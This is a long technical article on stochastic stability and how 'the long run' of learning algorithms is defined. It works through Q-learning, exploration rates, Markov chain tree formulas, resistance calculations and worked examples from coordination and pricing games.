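# Stochastic Stability and Stationary Behaviour: What Vanishing-Exploration Analysis Says About the Long Run of Learning Algorithms

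## Learning with exploration, and four meanings of "the long run"

Stochastic stability is a concept from game theory that helps predict the behaviour of agents that learn by trial and error. Such agents mostly repeat what has worked best so far, but occasionally they try something at random. These random trials keep moving the group from one pattern of behaviour to another. A pattern is stochastically stable if the share of time the group spends in it does not shrink to zero as the random trials become vanishingly rare. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the idea in 1990. Economists used it to choose among equilibria in games that have several, and since 2007 researchers have also applied it to software that sets prices.

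*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated two shops that each let a learning program set their prices. In every period, each program picked one of 15 prices, recorded its profit and revised its estimate of what that price earns. The prices ranged from a little below the competitive level to a little above the level a monopolist would choose. The programs picked prices at random at first, then increasingly picked the price with the highest estimate. If they never completely stopped trying random prices, what would they charge in the long run?

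The question has no single answer because researchers use "the long run" for at least four different mathematical objects. The same two programs can charge high prices in the long run under one meaning and low prices under another. Explaining how requires two simple games, the learning rule, and a few terms for describing random processes.

### Two games

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates or defects. For the two shops, cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting the other. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

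| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Mutual defection is the only one here, although both players would do better if they both cooperated. When the game is repeated, a player that remembers the last round can punish a defection, and the threat of punishment can make cooperation worthwhile for players that care enough about future payoffs.

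A coordination game poses a different problem.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **B** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both players choosing A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both choosing B. Both players earn more when they both choose A, but A is the riskier choice. Against an opponent who plays each action half the time, A earns 2 on average and B earns 2.5, which makes B the risk-dominant equilibrium. A earns more than B only when the opponent plays A more than two-thirds of the time. The definition of Nash equilibrium does not determine which of the two the players will reach, and stochastic stability was meant to predict this.

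### Q-learning and two ways to explore

Q-learning is a rule that keeps a table of numbers, the Q-values, each an estimate of the total payoff that follows from an action. A program without memory needs only one number per action. After it takes action a and receives payoff π, it revises that action's entry and leaves the others alone:

Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α [π + δ max Q]

The learning rate α is the weight given to the new observation, ranging from 0, where the program learns nothing, to 1, where the new observation replaces the old estimate. The discount factor δ is the weight of the next period's payoff relative to the current one's. The term "max Q" is the largest entry in the table, used as an estimate of all later payoffs.

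Suppose two such learners play the prisoner's dilemma above with δ = 0.5 and have cooperated for a long time. A payoff of 3 in every period is worth 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6, so each learner's estimate for cooperating settles at 6. Suppose also that each learner's estimate for defecting is 4, and that one learner tries defecting once while the other cooperates. It receives 5 and adds half of its best estimate, which gives 5 + 3 = 8. It then moves its estimate for defecting a fraction α of the way from 4 to 8. With α = 0.1 the estimate rises to 4.4, which is still below 6, so the learner goes back to cooperating. With α = 0.6 it rises to 6.4, so the learner now prefers to defect and cooperation breaks up after a single random trial.

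Random trials come from the exploration rule. Under ε-greedy exploration, the program draws an action at random from all the actions with probability ε, the exploration rate, and otherwise plays the action with the highest estimate. With two actions, it plays the one with the lower estimate with probability ε/2, since half of the random draws pick the action it already preferred. The main alternative is Boltzmann (or logit) exploration, which gives every action a probability proportional to e^(Q(a)/τ), where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is.

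The size of a mistake affects how often Boltzmann exploration makes it, but not how often ε-greedy exploration does. With ε = 0.1, ε-greedy gives the worse of two actions 5 per cent of the choices, whether its estimate is 1 point lower or 2. With τ = 0.5, Boltzmann exploration gives it about 12 per cent when the gap is 1 and 1.8 per cent when the gap is 2. Halving ε halves both of the ε-greedy figures. Halving τ cuts the Boltzmann figures to 1.8 and 0.03 per cent, so the frequency of the larger mistake falls by a much greater factor.

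A single learner in an unchanging environment can let its exploration rate fall towards zero. Calvano and colleagues cite the standard result that Q-learning finds the best policy if the learner keeps trying every action, however rarely, while its choices tend towards the greedy one. This guarantee does not carry over to two learners, because each is part of the other's environment and each keeps changing. Markets change too. In *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026) count persistent exploration among the common features of multi-agent learning in real-world settings, and give adaptability as part of the reason.

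### The learners as a Markov chain

A Markov chain is a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state. Two Q-learners without memory fit this description. Their current estimates determine the probabilities of their next actions, the actions determine the payoffs, and the learners use the payoffs to update their estimates. The state of the chain is therefore the pair of tables that hold these estimates, as *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2026) defines it. If the learners condition on last period's actions, the state also includes those actions, and the tables grow quickly. With 15 prices and one period of memory, there are 225 possible pairs of past prices, and each program in the baseline experiment of Calvano and colleagues kept 3,375 estimates.

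The state must include more than visible behaviour. Suppose two pairs of learners both cooperate, with α = 0.1 and an estimate of 6 for cooperation, but the estimates for defecting are 4 in one pair and 5.9 in the other. An observer cannot tell the pairs apart, yet a single successful defection would raise a learner's estimate in the second pair from 5.9 to 6.11 and make it switch to defecting, while a learner in the first pair would keep cooperating. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, meet this problem in the prisoner's dilemma with one period of memory. A strategy in that game names an action for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round, so there are 16 strategies and 256 pairs of them. The pairs of strategies do not form a Markov chain, so Meylahn and Schäfer treat them as the visible part of a larger one.

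Without exploration, two learners who cooperate with estimates of 6 for cooperating and 4 for defecting will stay exactly as they are. This is an absorbing state, one that the process never leaves without exploration. The same is true if the estimate for defecting is 4.4 instead of 4, or if both learners defect with estimates of 2 for defecting and 1 for cooperating. A recurrent class is a set of states that the process can move among forever but never leaves without exploration, and an absorbing state is a recurrent class with one member. When a chain has several recurrent classes, where it ends up depends on where it began and on early luck.

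Exploration connects these sets, and the chain then has a unique stationary distribution. This distribution gives the share of time the chain spends in each state over an infinite run at fixed parameters, and its probabilities stay the same after one more period. Xu and Zhao get uniqueness by confining the estimates to a finite grid, since computers store numbers with finite precision. Uniqueness is harder to prove if the estimates can take any real value. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, for a small enough learning rate, the process keeps returning to every pair of strategies in which each is a best response to some strategy. Their simulations support the conjecture that the shares of time settle down to one distribution.

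Two more terms concern runs of finite length. The occupation time of a state is the fraction of a run that the process spends there, and this fraction approaches the stationary share as the run gets longer. The mixing time is how long it takes for the starting point to stop noticeably affecting the distribution over states. Levin and Peres's textbook *Markov Chains and Mixing Times* covers both the distributions and the times.

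A chain with two states shows how separate the shares and the times are. Squeeze all the detail of the two pricing programs into the states High and Low, for the prices they charge. In each period the pair leaves High with probability a and leaves Low with probability b. Let h be the stationary share of High. Over a long run the pair must move from High to Low as often as it moves back, so

h · a = (1 − h) · b, which gives h = b/(a + b).

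Low has the remaining share, a/(a + b). Each state's share is large when the *other* state is easy to leave.

The stationary shares depend only on the ratio of a to b, but the speed at which the chain approaches them depends on the sum of a and b. Each period, the gap between the current probability of High and its stationary share is multiplied by 1 − a − b. With a = 0.01 and b = 0.001, High has a stationary share of 1/11, about 9 per cent, and the gap takes about 125 periods to fall to a quarter of its size. Dividing both probabilities by a thousand leaves the shares unchanged, but the gap then takes about 126,000 periods to fall that far.

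### Four objects with one name

The ambiguity is old. In *Muddling Through*, Binmore and Samuelson (1994) split time into a short, a medium, a long and an "ultralong" run. In their long run, a population reaches an equilibrium that depends on where it began. Its history stops mattering only in the ultralong run, when random shocks move it between equilibria many times. They note that Kandori, Mailath and Rob, whose 1993 model is one of the founding works of the field, use "long-run equilibrium" for what *Muddling Through* calls an ultralong-run equilibrium. Even with clearer names for the time spans, one must also say what happens to the exploration rate in the meantime.

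The two-state chain can illustrate all four meanings once its leaving probabilities depend on ε. Suppose leaving High takes one exploratory move that works one time in a hundred, so a = ε/100, and leaving Low takes two simultaneous exploratory moves, so b = ε². The stationary share of High is then ε/(0.01 + ε).

The **stationary distribution at a fixed exploration rate** gives the share of time the programs charge high prices if they explore at rate ε for ever. That share is 91 per cent at ε = 0.1, 50 per cent at 0.01, and 9 per cent at 0.001. Meylahn and Schäfer study this distribution for Q-learners. Their economic reason is that the harm high prices do to customers depends on how long the prices last as well as how high they are.

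**The limit of those distributions as ε goes to zero.** The stochastically stable states are those that keep a positive share as exploration becomes arbitrarily rare. In the example, the share of High goes to zero and that of Low goes to one, so only Low is stochastically stable. One must first let the process run for ever at each exploration rate, and then compare the results at lower and lower rates. No single run of the programs can do this, because the limit is defined over a family of processes. It is nevertheless the most common meaning in the theoretical literature. *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence* (Sandholm and Pauzner, 1997) explains that the "long run equilibria" of Kandori, Mailath and Rob are the states that keep positive weight in this limit. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) still uses "long-run outcomes"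 in the same sense, with the probability of errors in the learners' statistical tests vanishing along with exploration.

**The outcome of one run in which ε falls over time** is the state where the programs come to rest if exploration fades while they are learning. This is easy to confuse with the limit because ε goes to zero in both, but here ε changes within a single process. If it falls fast enough, random trials can stop before the process reaches the stochastically stable state. The process then stays where it is permanently, which is called lock-in. Calvano and colleagues let the rate fall as e^(−βt), where t counts the periods. When that schedule is applied to the two-state chain, the pair ends in High in about 8 per cent of runs with β = 0.00001 and in about 69 per cent with β = 0.001. The outcome therefore depends on how fast exploration fades, and that speed does not appear in the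 stationary distributions.

"The long run" can mean what someone would see by watching the programs for a given number of periods. At ε = 0.001, High has a stationary share of only 9 per cent, but a pair that starts in High has a 90 per cent chance of staying there without a break for the first 10,000 periods. An observer with data from only those 10,000 periods would most likely conclude that high prices are permanent.

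Every simulation is finite, so someone has to decide when to stop it. Calvano and colleagues stopped a run once each program's preferred price, for every pair of past prices, had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive periods. In the middle of their range of settings, this took about 850,000 periods on average, or 97 years if the programs changed prices once an hour. Their results therefore describe finite runs in which exploration fades.

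Meylahn and Schäfer kept exploration constant and ran the learners for 200 million periods from ten sets of initial estimates. They accepted a setting as stationary only if the occupation times of the main strategy pairs differed by less than 5 percentage points across the ten runs. Some settings with low learning and exploration rates failed this test because the learners' behaviour still depended on the initial estimates at the end of the runs.

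## Stochastic stability: the definition and how it is computed

Stochastic stability began as a correction to evolutionary stability, an idea from biology. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, when almost everyone in a population uses it, the few mutants who try something else do worse and cannot displace it. This definition considers only a single small disturbance. The concept of an attractor in dynamical systems, a set of states to which a system returns after a small push, has the same limitation. Foster and Young (1990), in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, argued that evolutionary stability fails to capture long-run stability when random shocks keep arriving, because a population can recover from many small shocks and still move to a different state when several coincide. They defined stability for systems under continual shocks and showed that it differs from both older concepts.

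Economists took up the idea to choose among multiple equilibria. For example, in one game, two people choose between keyboard layouts and earn 5 each if both pick Dvorak, 4 each if both pick QWERTY and nothing if they differ. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. *An Algorithm for Computing Stochastically Stable Distributions* (Wicks and Greenwald, 2012; first presented in 2005) uses this game to show why ordinary learning models do not predict a single outcome. If each player repeatedly picks the best reply to what the other has done, the pair can end up at either equilibrium, depending on where they start. Even the counts from a thousand simulated runs would partly reflect the choice of starting points. Occasional mistakes remove this dependence because they keep the pair moving between the two equilibria.

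Two papers in the January 1993 issue of *Econometrica* turned this observation into a method. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, modelled a finite population in which successful strategies spread and mutations can occur in every period. They found that mutations drastically reduce the set of equilibria, and that in symmetric two-action games with two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant one remains. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), different people play the same game repeatedly. Each player chooses a best reply based on incomplete information about past play, and occasionally makes a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, one coordination equilibrium typically prevails almost all of the time. Young also proved a general theorem about Markov processes with rare mistakes, which most later work relies on.

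### Regular perturbations and resistance

The theorem applies to a family of Markov chains on the same finite set of states, one for each exploration rate ε. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (Shah and Marden, 2026) gives the three conditions in the form researchers now use. A family that meets all three is a regular perturbation of the chain without exploration.

1. For every sufficiently small positive ε, the chain can get from any state to any other and has a unique stationary distribution that it approaches from every start.
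2. As ε goes to zero, every transition probability approaches its value in the chain without exploration.
3. Every transition that exploration makes possible has a probability that shrinks like c · ε^r, where c is a positive constant and r is zero or more.

The exponent r is the resistance of the transition. A transition that can happen without exploration has resistance 0. One that needs two players to explore in the same period usually has resistance 2, because two independent events of probability ε both occur with probability ε². A transition that cannot happen at any exploration rate has infinite resistance. In the two-state pricing chain of the previous section, the programs leave High with probability ε/100 and leave Low with probability ε². The resistances are therefore 1 and 2, and the constants are 1/100 and 1.

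The third condition excludes probabilities that do not behave like powers of ε. For example, e^(−1/ε) shrinks faster than any power, so no finite r describes it. Boltzmann exploration satisfies the condition if ε is defined as e^(−1/τ), where τ is the temperature. The probability of a mistake that lowers the payoff by g shrinks like e^(−g/τ), which is ε^g but not a power of τ. The resistance of the mistake is therefore g, the payoff lost.

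Resistances add up along a path, so a transition of resistance 2 followed by one of resistance 1 makes a path of resistance 3. To compare recurrent classes, one finds the path with the lowest total resistance between each pair. Movement within a class has zero resistance, and so does movement into a class from a state that the chain would leave even without exploration.

### The tree formula

The stationary distribution of a two-state Markov chain is easy to compute because the probability flow must be equal in both directions. With more states, the chain can take many routes between them, and the Markov chain tree theorem accounts for all of these routes.

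To build a tree rooted at state z, draw one arrow out of every state except z, so that anyone who follows the arrows from any starting point arrives at z. The weight of the tree is the product of the transition probabilities on its arrows. Let w(z) be the sum of the weights of all the trees rooted at z. The stationary share of z is then

π(z) = w(z) / (sum of w over all states).

We can check the formula on the two-state chain. The only tree rooted at High is the arrow from Low to High, which has weight b, and the only tree rooted at Low is the reverse arrow, which has weight a. The formula therefore gives High a share of b/(a + b), as before.

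The proof is short. Take a tree rooted at z and add an arrow out of z. The result is a diagram in which every state has one outgoing arrow and the only loop passes through z. Now remove the arrow by which the loop enters z, which comes from some state y. What remains is a tree rooted at y. Each diagram therefore counts once as a tree at z plus an exit from z, and once as a tree at some y plus a move from y to z. The total weight is the same either way, so

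w(z) · (probability of leaving z) = sum over y of w(y) · (probability of moving from y to z).

The flow out of z equals the flow into it, which is what makes a distribution stationary.

The formula also shows why the constants do not affect which states keep a positive share. Each arrow has a probability close to c · ε^r, so the weight of a tree is close to a constant times ε raised to the sum of its resistances. Let m be the smallest such sum among trees with any root. Dividing every w(z) by ε^m leaves the shares unchanged. As ε goes to zero, the trees with sum m keep a positive weight. Every other tree keeps at least one factor of ε, so its weight goes to zero, even if a constant of 1/100 delays this. A state therefore keeps a positive share only if one of its own trees has the sum m.

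The stochastic potential of a state is the smallest total resistance among the trees rooted at it. Young's theorem uses trees whose nodes are recurrent classes instead of single states, which usually makes the trees much smaller. For a regular perturbation, the stationary distributions converge to a limit as ε goes to zero, and this limit is a stationary distribution of the chain without exploration. A state is stochastically stable if and only if it belongs to a recurrent class with the lowest stochastic potential.

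### A chain with three states

Suppose that X, Y and Z are each absorbing without exploration, and that exploration allows moves with these resistances: 2 from X to Y, 1 from Y to X, 1 from Y to Z, 3 from Z to Y, and 4 in either direction between X and Z. Each state is the root of three trees.

| Root | Trees and their total resistance | Stochastic potential |
|---|---|---|
| X | Z→Y→X: 4; Y→X and Z→X: 5; Y→Z→X: 5 | 4 |
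| Y | X→Y and Z→Y: 5; Z→X→Y: 6; X→Z→Y: 7 | 5 |
| Z | X→Y→Z: 3; X→Z and Y→Z: 5; Y→X→Z: 5 | 3 |

Z has the lowest potential, so it is the only stochastically stable state. Its minimum-resistance tree goes from X to Z through Y because the resistances on that route total 3, while the direct move has resistance 4. When exploration is rare, the chain therefore nearly always goes through Y to get from X to Z.

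If all the constants equal 1, the tree weights are ε⁴ + 2ε⁵ for X, ε⁵ + ε⁶ + ε⁷ for Y and ε³ + 2ε⁵ for Z. At ε = 0.1, the shares are about 10.4 per cent for X, 1.0 per cent for Y and 88.6 per cent for Z. Z's share rises to 99.0 per cent at ε = 0.01. The potentials of X and Z differ by 1, so X's share falls roughly in proportion to ε.

The tree calculation is needed because the state that is hardest to leave is not always stochastically stable. In this example it is, since the easiest exits from X, Y and Z have resistances of 2, 1 and 3, and Z is stochastically stable. But suppose instead that leaving X for either of the others has resistance 3, moving between Y and Z in either direction has resistance 2, and moving to X from either has resistance 10. X is now the hardest state to leave, but its potential is 12, while Y and Z have potentials of 5 each. The chain stays in X for a long time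 whenever it gets there, but it gets there so rarely that the share of time it spends in X goes to zero as exploration vanishes.

In this last example Y and Z tie, and both are stochastically stable. The resistances do not determine what share of time the process spends in each. If all the constants equal 1, it spends half its time in each, but doubling the probability of the move from Z to Y raises Y's share to two-thirds and lowers Z's to one-third. The constants therefore affect the limit only through how time is split among states with the same potential.

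### Ten players and two conventions

Suppose ten players repeatedly play the coordination game of the previous section, in which A earns 4 against A and 0 against B, while B earns 3 and 2. Each looks at how many of the ten, itself included, chose A in the last period, and selects the action that would earn more against that mix. Then each player independently flips to the other action with probability ε. (An ε-greedy player would flip with probability ε/2, which changes the constants but not the resistances.)

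A earns more only when over two-thirds of the group chose it, which in a group of ten means at least seven players. Without flips, a group with seven or more A-players moves to all-A in one period, and a group with six or fewer moves to all-B. These two states are absorbing, and the mixed states are transient.

Starting from all-A, if three players flip, seven A's remain and everyone goes back to A in the next period. If four flip, only six A's remain, so everyone prefers B and the group moves to all-B without further exploration. The resistance from all-A to all-B is therefore 4. In the other direction, seven players must flip at the same time before A becomes the better reply, so the resistance is 7.

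With only two recurrent classes, each root has a single tree. The tree rooted at all-B is the move from all-A to all-B, so all-B has a potential of 4. All-A has a potential of 7, from the reverse move. All-B is therefore the stochastically stable state, although everyone earns 2 there and would earn 4 in all-A. There are 210 ways to choose four players out of ten and 120 ways to choose seven, so the long-run share of periods spent in all-A is close to (120/210) · ε³ when ε is small. At ε = 0.01 that is less than one period in a million, but a group that starts in all-A stays there for about half a million periods on average.

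Which equilibrium is stochastically stable here depends on a payoff that nobody earns at either one. Suppose B against A pays 0 instead of 3, and nothing else changes. If a fraction p of the group chose A, then A earns 4p and B earns 2(1 − p), so A is better whenever p is above one-third. Leaving all-A takes seven flips and leaving all-B takes four, so all-A is stochastically stable. The equilibrium payoffs are still 4 and 2, but A does better against a mixed group relative to B than it did before, and risk dominance measures this relative performance in a two-action game.

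### Log-linear learning

For log-linear learning in one family of games, the trees are unnecessary because the stationary distribution has a simple formula at every noise level. *Path to Stochastic Stability* (Jaleel and Shamma, 2018) describes the learning rule as follows. In each period, one player is selected at random while the others repeat their last actions. The selected player computes what each of its actions would earn against those repeated actions, then picks one with probability proportional to e^(payoff/T), where T is the temperature. This is Boltzmann exploration applied to actual payoffs instead of learned estimates.

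The games are potential games, which means that there is a single function φ such that whenever one player changes its action alone, its payoff changes by exactly as much as φ does. For example, in the original coordination game with two players, a player loses 1 by switching to B when both play A, and loses 2 by switching to A when both play B. If we set φ to 0 when the players mismatch, then φ is 1 when both play A and 2 when both play B.

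Under log-linear learning, the share of time that the players spend at a combination of actions a is

π(a) = e^(φ(a)/T) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(φ/T) over all combinations. Physicists know this as the Gibbs distribution. As T falls to zero, it concentrates on the combinations with the highest φ, so the stochastically stable states are the ones that maximise the potential. In the coordination game the shares are:

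| Temperature T | Both play B | Both play A | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.0% | 22.5% | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.25 | 98.1% | 1.8% | 0.07% |

The trees give the same answer. With ε = e^(−1/T), the resistance of a change is the payoff the player forgoes by making it. Leaving the A equilibrium has resistance 1, and the other player can then follow to B with resistance 0. Leaving the B equilibrium has resistance 2. Mutual B therefore has the lower potential by 1, and the ratio of the two shares in the table is exactly ε.

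The prisoner's dilemma is also a potential game. With the payoffs of the previous section, φ can be set to 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 when only one player defects and 3 for mutual defection. Log-linear learners without memory therefore spend nearly all their time defecting when the temperature is low. In this game φ is highest where the players' combined payoff is lowest, so it is not a measure of welfare.

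### From economics to multi-agent learning

Computer scientists who wanted to predict the behaviour of learning programs faced the economists' problem of several equilibria. They also faced a practical problem, because the number of trees grows rapidly with the number of states. If every state can reach every other, ten states have a hundred million trees for each root. Efficient algorithms find the tree with the least resistance without listing the rest, which is why Borowski, Marden and colleagues (2013), in *Coarse resistance tree methods for stochastic stability analysis*, describe resistance trees as computationally efficient. But they also list the need to find a minimum tree for every state among the method's main limitations.

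Computing the stationary distribution directly at ε = 0.01, then at 0.001, and so on, avoids the trees but can give wrong answers. Wicks and Greenwald constructed a five-state chain whose limit distribution is 1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 0. At ε = 0.001, Mathematica gave the first two states 37 per cent each, and Matlab gave them 31 per cent each. At still smaller ε, Mathematica gave them half each, and Matlab found no unique answer. The chain crosses between two pairs of states with probabilities of order ε⁵, which at ε = 0.001 are so small that rounding errors swamp them.

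Wicks and Greenwald therefore devised the first exact algorithm for the limit distribution. It begins by setting ε to zero and merging states that can reach one another without exploration, while recording the share of time the chain spends in each. When no such groups remain, it speeds up the clock until the most probable exploratory moves become ordinary ones, and repeats. In the three-state chain, speeding up the clock by a factor of 1/ε makes the moves out of Y ordinary, so Y becomes transient. Speeding up X and Z by another factor of 1/ε makes the move from X to Y ordinary as well. The chain continues from Y to Z, so X becomes transient too and only Z is left. The stochastically stable states are the ones that never become transient.

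They applied the algorithm to Young's learning model, in which each player remembers its opponent's last m moves, draws a random sample of s of them and plays a best reply to the sample. With probability ε, it instead picks an action at random. In the keyboard game with m = s = 1, the limit distribution puts probability 1/4 on each of the four keyboard combinations, so the players mismatch half the time and Dvorak's higher payoff has no effect. This happens because each player copies the other's last move. If they mismatch, they swap keyboards every period and stay mismatched until one makes a mistake. A single mistake can also start this cycle.

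In a second coordination game, the risk-dominant convention was the only stochastically stable state whenever s was at least 2, for every memory length tested, up to 4. Young's result requires a large enough memory and a sample at most half as large as the memory, so these computations suggest that the result may also hold outside those conditions.

Stochastic stability does not always pick one equilibrium. In the battle of the sexes, a man and a woman want to go out together, but one prefers the ballet and the other football. The payoffs are symmetric, so neither equilibrium is favoured over the other. For nearly all the settings that Wicks and Greenwald tried, the limit distribution put probability one half on each event. With m = s = 2, it put one third on each event and one third on a three-step cycle in which the players follow neither convention.

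Learning programs also tend to have continuous internal states, for which a theorem about finite chains is not enough. Georgios Chasparis has worked on this problem for learning automata, which keep no estimates of value. Each agent holds a list x of probabilities for its actions, and after taking an action and earning a payoff u it updates the list by

x ← x + α · u · (e − x),

where α is a constant step size and e is the list that puts all the probability on the action just taken. With two equally likely actions, α = 0.05 and a payoff of 4, the probability of the chosen action rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A payoff of 1 also raises it, to 0.525. Any action that earns something positive becomes more likely, so an unlucky agent can talk itself into a poor action and never try the alternative again. The remedy is to make each agent pick an action at random with a small probability λ.

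Chasparis (2017), in *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Perturbed Learning Automata with Constant Step-Size*, showed that in any game where every payoff is positive, the long-run distribution concentrates, as λ goes to zero, on states in which each agent has committed to a single action. Earlier proofs could rule out permanent mixing only under strong conditions, such as the existence of a potential function. The result does not rule out committed states that are not Nash equilibria. A further paper, *Stochastic Stability of Perturbed Learning Automata in Positive-Utility Games* (2017), compared the committed states by their resistances as the step size goes to zero, and applied the comparison to coordination games.

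Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part B*, extends the analysis to weakly acyclic games. In these games, players can reach a Nash equilibrium from any combination of actions through a sequence of changes by one player at a time, each benefiting the player who makes it. Each agent also tracks a slowly moving average of its payoffs, called its aspiration level, and reinforces an action less when its payoff is below that level. With this change, the stochastically stable states are the Nash equilibria in which no player randomises. Under further conditions, only the efficient equilibrium is stochastically stable. Chasparis notes that independent Q-learners have much weaker guarantees, and that convergence in general many-player games is still an open question.

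Other researchers start from the outcome and design a learning rule that makes it stochastically stable. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (Wang and Wu, 2025) builds on such a result, using Young's theorem to select among equilibria when players statistically test their beliefs about one another. Such a design works only if every player adopts the rule. Shah and Marden examine a rule under which players settle on the actions that maximise the sum of their payoffs, which in their prisoner's dilemma is mutual cooperation. They then let one player cooperate unconditionally while the other follows the rule.

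The second player can be content with cooperating, content with defecting, or discontent. Leaving either content state has resistance c, where c is at least 2. Becoming content again has resistance 0.5b for cooperating and 0.2b for defecting, where b is at most 1. The potentials are c + 0.5b for cooperating, c + 0.2b for defecting and 2c for discontent. Defecting has the lowest potential, so it is the only stochastically stable state.

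### The exact content of the theorem

For any tolerance, say 1 per cent, Young's theorem guarantees a positive exploration rate below which the process spends at least 99 per cent of its time in the stable states, but it does not give that rate. In the three-state chain with all constants equal to 1, Z reaches 99 per cent at about ε = 0.01. In the pricing chain, the stable state Low reaches 99 per cent only when ε falls to about 0.0001.

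The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. The tree formula shows that the share of an unstable state falls like ε raised to the difference between its potential and the lowest potential. But converting that power into a percentage requires the constants that the resistance calculation leaves out.

The definition also contains no time scale. In the two-state chain, making both moves a thousand times rarer left the shares unchanged. In a chain of any size, multiplying every probability of moving to another state by ε⁵ also leaves the shares unchanged. Every resistance rises by 5, and since all the trees have the same number of arrows, every potential rises by the same amount. The same states are stable, although the process may take much longer to reach them.

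Two rules can also share a limit when neither is a slowed version of the other. Jaleel and Shamma compare log-linear learning with Metropolis learning. In Metropolis learning, the chosen player draws one alternative action at random and switches to it if its payoff is at least as high as that of the current action. Otherwise, the player switches with a probability that falls exponentially with the loss in payoff. Both rules have the same Gibbs distribution at every temperature, so they have the same stochastically stable states. They reach those states by different paths and at different speeds, which matters for an engineered system with a limited lifetime.

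## The same process at a fixed exploration rate

Suppose that a process moves between two states, A and B. In each period it leaves A with probability 50ε² and leaves B with probability 0.05ε. Leaving A has resistance 2 and leaving B has resistance 1, so A is the stochastically stable state. A's stationary share at a given exploration rate is

0.05ε / (50ε² + 0.05ε) = 1 / (1 + 1000ε).

| ε | Probability of leaving A | Probability of leaving B | Share of time in A |
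|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 1.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 9.1% |
| 0.001 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 | 50% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 0.000005 | 90.9% |
| 0.00001 | 0.000000005 | 0.0000005 | 99.0% |

These are shares of an infinite run, so waiting longer does not change them. With ε = 0.01, a rate most people would call low, the process spends ten periods in B for every period in A. It spends more time in A than in B only when ε falls below 0.001.

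The 1000 in the formula is the ratio of the two constants, 50 divided by 0.05, and the resistance calculation leaves it out. The pricing chain in the first section had a ratio of 100, which is why its two states had equal shares at ε = 0.01.

### Where the constants come from

Constants of this size can easily arise. Suppose two ε-greedy learners have 20 prices each, and B breaks up when one particular learner tries one particular price. That learner explores with probability ε and then picks that price one time in 20, so B breaks up with probability 0.05ε.

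Suppose that A breaks up only after two exploratory moves. The two moves need not come in the same period, because a surprising payoff affects a Q-learner's estimates for some time afterwards. Say that after any trial by either learner, a second trial by either of them within 25 periods breaks up A half the time. A first trial happens with probability of about 2ε per period, and a second follows within the 25 periods with probability of about 50ε. Half of these pairs succeed, which gives 2ε · 50ε · ½ = 50ε². (At ε = 0.01 the approximation is rough. The chance of a second trial is nearer 39 per cent than 50, and A's share is about 11 per cent instead of 9.)

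The constant therefore depends on how many exploratory sequences can cause an exit, how likely the agents are to draw each one, and how often each one succeeds. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *On convergence rates of game theoretic reinforcement learning algorithms*, write out these factors for a rule under which each player repeats whichever of its last two actions earned more, and sometimes explores. A player that must explore to reach a particular action contributes a factor of ε divided by its number of actions, so two such players with 15 actions each contribute ε²/225. When payoffs are noisy, a player that does not explore also contributes a factor, since noise can make the worse of its two actions look better. Ten players form 45 pairs, so an exit that any two of them can cause is 45 times as likely as one that requires a specific pair, though all exits that need two players to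 explore have resistance 2.

### From the limit to a positive rate

The usual argument for applying the limit to working systems has two premises and a conclusion:

1. As ε goes to zero, the stationary distributions converge to a limit.
2. The agents in question explore at a low rate.
3. Therefore the limit approximately describes how these agents spend their time.

The conclusion does not follow, although the first premise is true of every regular perturbation and the second is often true. If both constants in the example are changed to 1, the premises still hold at ε = 0.01, but A's share is 99 per cent instead of 9. Choosing a lower rate does not fix the argument, because for any positive ε there are constants that put B ahead without changing the resistances.

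The argument needs a third premise, a bound on the distance between the stationary distribution at the agents' actual exploration rate and the limit. A common measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' shares for each state. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no state in common. In the example, this distance equals B's share, which is always less than 1000ε, where 1000 is the discarded ratio. For the distance to be at most 0.01, ε must be about 0.00001 or lower.

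### Published bounds

Hu and colleagues prove that the distance from the limit is at most C · ε for their learning rule. This follows from the tree formula, because the terms that vanish in the limit are smaller than the leading ones by at least a factor of ε. They also give a formula for C when payoffs have no noise. For two players with two actions each and equal exploration rates, C is about 10⁵². They measure distance by the full sum of absolute differences, which cannot exceed 2, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 10⁻⁵². The true distance may be far smaller, but the bound does not justify using the limit at any exploration rate a real system would have.

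*How small are small mutation rates?* (Wu, Gokhale and colleagues, 2012) gives a more useful result for populations that learn by imitation. At each step of the model, one of N individuals switches to the opposite strategy with probability μ. Otherwise, it compares its payoff with another individual's and may copy that individual's strategy. The mutation rate μ corresponds to ε. If mutations are rare enough, each new mutant dies out or takes over before the next one appears, so almost everyone uses the same strategy almost all the time. For most two-strategy games, the distance from the μ → 0 limit stays below a chosen tolerance if μ is less than that tolerance divided by a quantity of order N ln N.

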